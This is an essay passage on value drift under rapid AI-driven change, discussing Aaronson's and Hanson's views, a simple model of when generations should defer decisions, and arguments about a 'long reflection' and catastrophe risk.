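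Suppose Aaronson could take a pill that gave him, within a week, the outlook he would otherwise have at 90, through thousands of changes each as small as those of ordinary ageing. He might still refuse it. In ordinary ageing, people change their minds after reading something, losing an argument or raising a child, and they can resist some of the changes. With the pill, his outlook would still change in small steps, but he would lose the chance to resist any of them.

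Hanson suggested another explanation for the unease. According to Lantz, Hanson told Aaronson that the real discontinuity is a line around the space of human minds, which AI would cross. That would be a difference in kind even if the crossing took a thousand years.

### Time to judge the changes

Aaronson mentioned a novel by Rebecca Goldstein in which Plato visits the present and immediately accepts modern views on women and race. Aaronson found this implausible, but thought that after a decade here Plato might come to see it all as ordinary. If that decade brought a thousand years of change, the world Plato was getting used to would disappear before he had finished. Even if he did get used to it, he might not approve of it, because approval would require him to compare it with the alternatives and be able to reject it.

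In an online discussion of Hanson's 2023 conversations, one participant used this kind of judgement to argue for delay. The participant agreed with Hanson that values would drift without AI, and thought that aligning AI would not solve that problem. But the participant also thought that philosophy, perhaps with help from new technology, might eventually let people judge in detail which directions of drift are good. In the participant's view, it would be worth reaching that point before allowing much drift, and worth spending more than the next ten of the billion years ahead on the attempt.

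Of the reasons for caring about the date, this one best supports a difference in kind, because it concerns who decides how values change. It also undermines the assumption that the fast and slow versions end with the same values. If people with time to think would have rejected some of the changes, the slow version would end with different values. If they would have accepted all of them, both versions would reach the same values, but the fast one would still be value drift because people would not have chosen them.

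Waiting also has a price, because the people who eventually decide may want something different. *A model of value drift* describes a series of generations, each of which either makes an irreversible decision or leaves it to the next. Later generations know more about the world, but their preferences have moved. In a simplified version, let i be the amount of ignorance that each generation removes and p the amount by which preferences wander, both measured as variances. By the first generation's standards, waiting n generations is worth

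n(i − p).

It should wait if knowledge grows faster than preferences wander.

If people learn only by living through change, acceleration raises i and p by the same factor, and the choice between waiting and deciding stays the same. But if they also learn by thinking, and thinking takes time, they learn more for the same amount of drift when change is slower. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year's worth of change at the old pace moves preferences by 1 unit, and that people learn 0.5 units from living through it and 1 unit from each calendar year of thinking. At the old pace they learn 1.5 units for each unit of drift, so they should leave the decision to their successors. At 50 times the pace they learn only 0.52 units per unit of drift, so they should decide now. Fast change would therefore give people a reason to fix the future early, which is what Hanson most wants to avoid.

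Hanson's reply implies that thinking contributes almost nothing to learning. He told Grace that if people in 1960 had thought about computers for 20 years before building any more, they probably wouldn't have come up with much, because people often have to do a thing to learn about it. In the example, if thinking teaches nothing, people learn 0.5 units for each unit of drift at any speed, so slowing down doesn't help.

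This is a good objection to waiting until philosophers have worked everything out. It is a weaker objection to slowing down once there is something to study. A country could let AI run the courts in one city and watch for ten years before allowing it elsewhere. That would give it experience as well as time to think. Amodei favours a delay now but did not in 2023, for much the same reason.

Hanson also fears that a delay might never end. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), he rejected a proposal that humanity should spend a very long time working out what is valuable before it reshapes the universe. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested centuries or more, and MacAskill perhaps a million years. An authority that could prevent large changes everywhere for that long could probably prevent them for good. Voters might also keep rejecting such changes. Hanson and Aaronson both regard the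 rejection of nuclear power as a serious mistake, and Aaronson named genetic engineering and psychedelics as two other large changes that people rejected.

The participant who argued for delay accepted that it could permanently stifle the future, but thought that there were still many options between ten years and a billion. Existing dangers make the longer delays riskier. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of disaster is about 1 per cent over ten years and 63 per cent over a thousand, so a delay of a few years is much easier to defend than a very long one. Supporters of a long reflection therefore want humanity to reduce such risks drastically first. To have a 90 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years of reflection, it would need to cut the yearly risk a hundredfold, to about 0.001 per cent.

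One contributor to *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* thinks the disagreement is about values. On this reading, Hanson would agree that a long reflection makes the future more likely to be good by present standards, but that isn't his goal. This may explain why he is unwilling to accept a delay. But his claim that thinking teaches people little is factual, and someone who shares none of his values could still agree with it.

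AI might eventually do much of the thinking. If it also made moral philosophy advance 50 times faster, people would learn as much for each unit of drift as they did at the old pace. But answers in philosophy are among the hardest to check, so AI may speed up philosophy much less than engineering. Even if an AI's conclusions were right, people would need time to understand the reasons for them before they could themselves endorse the changes.
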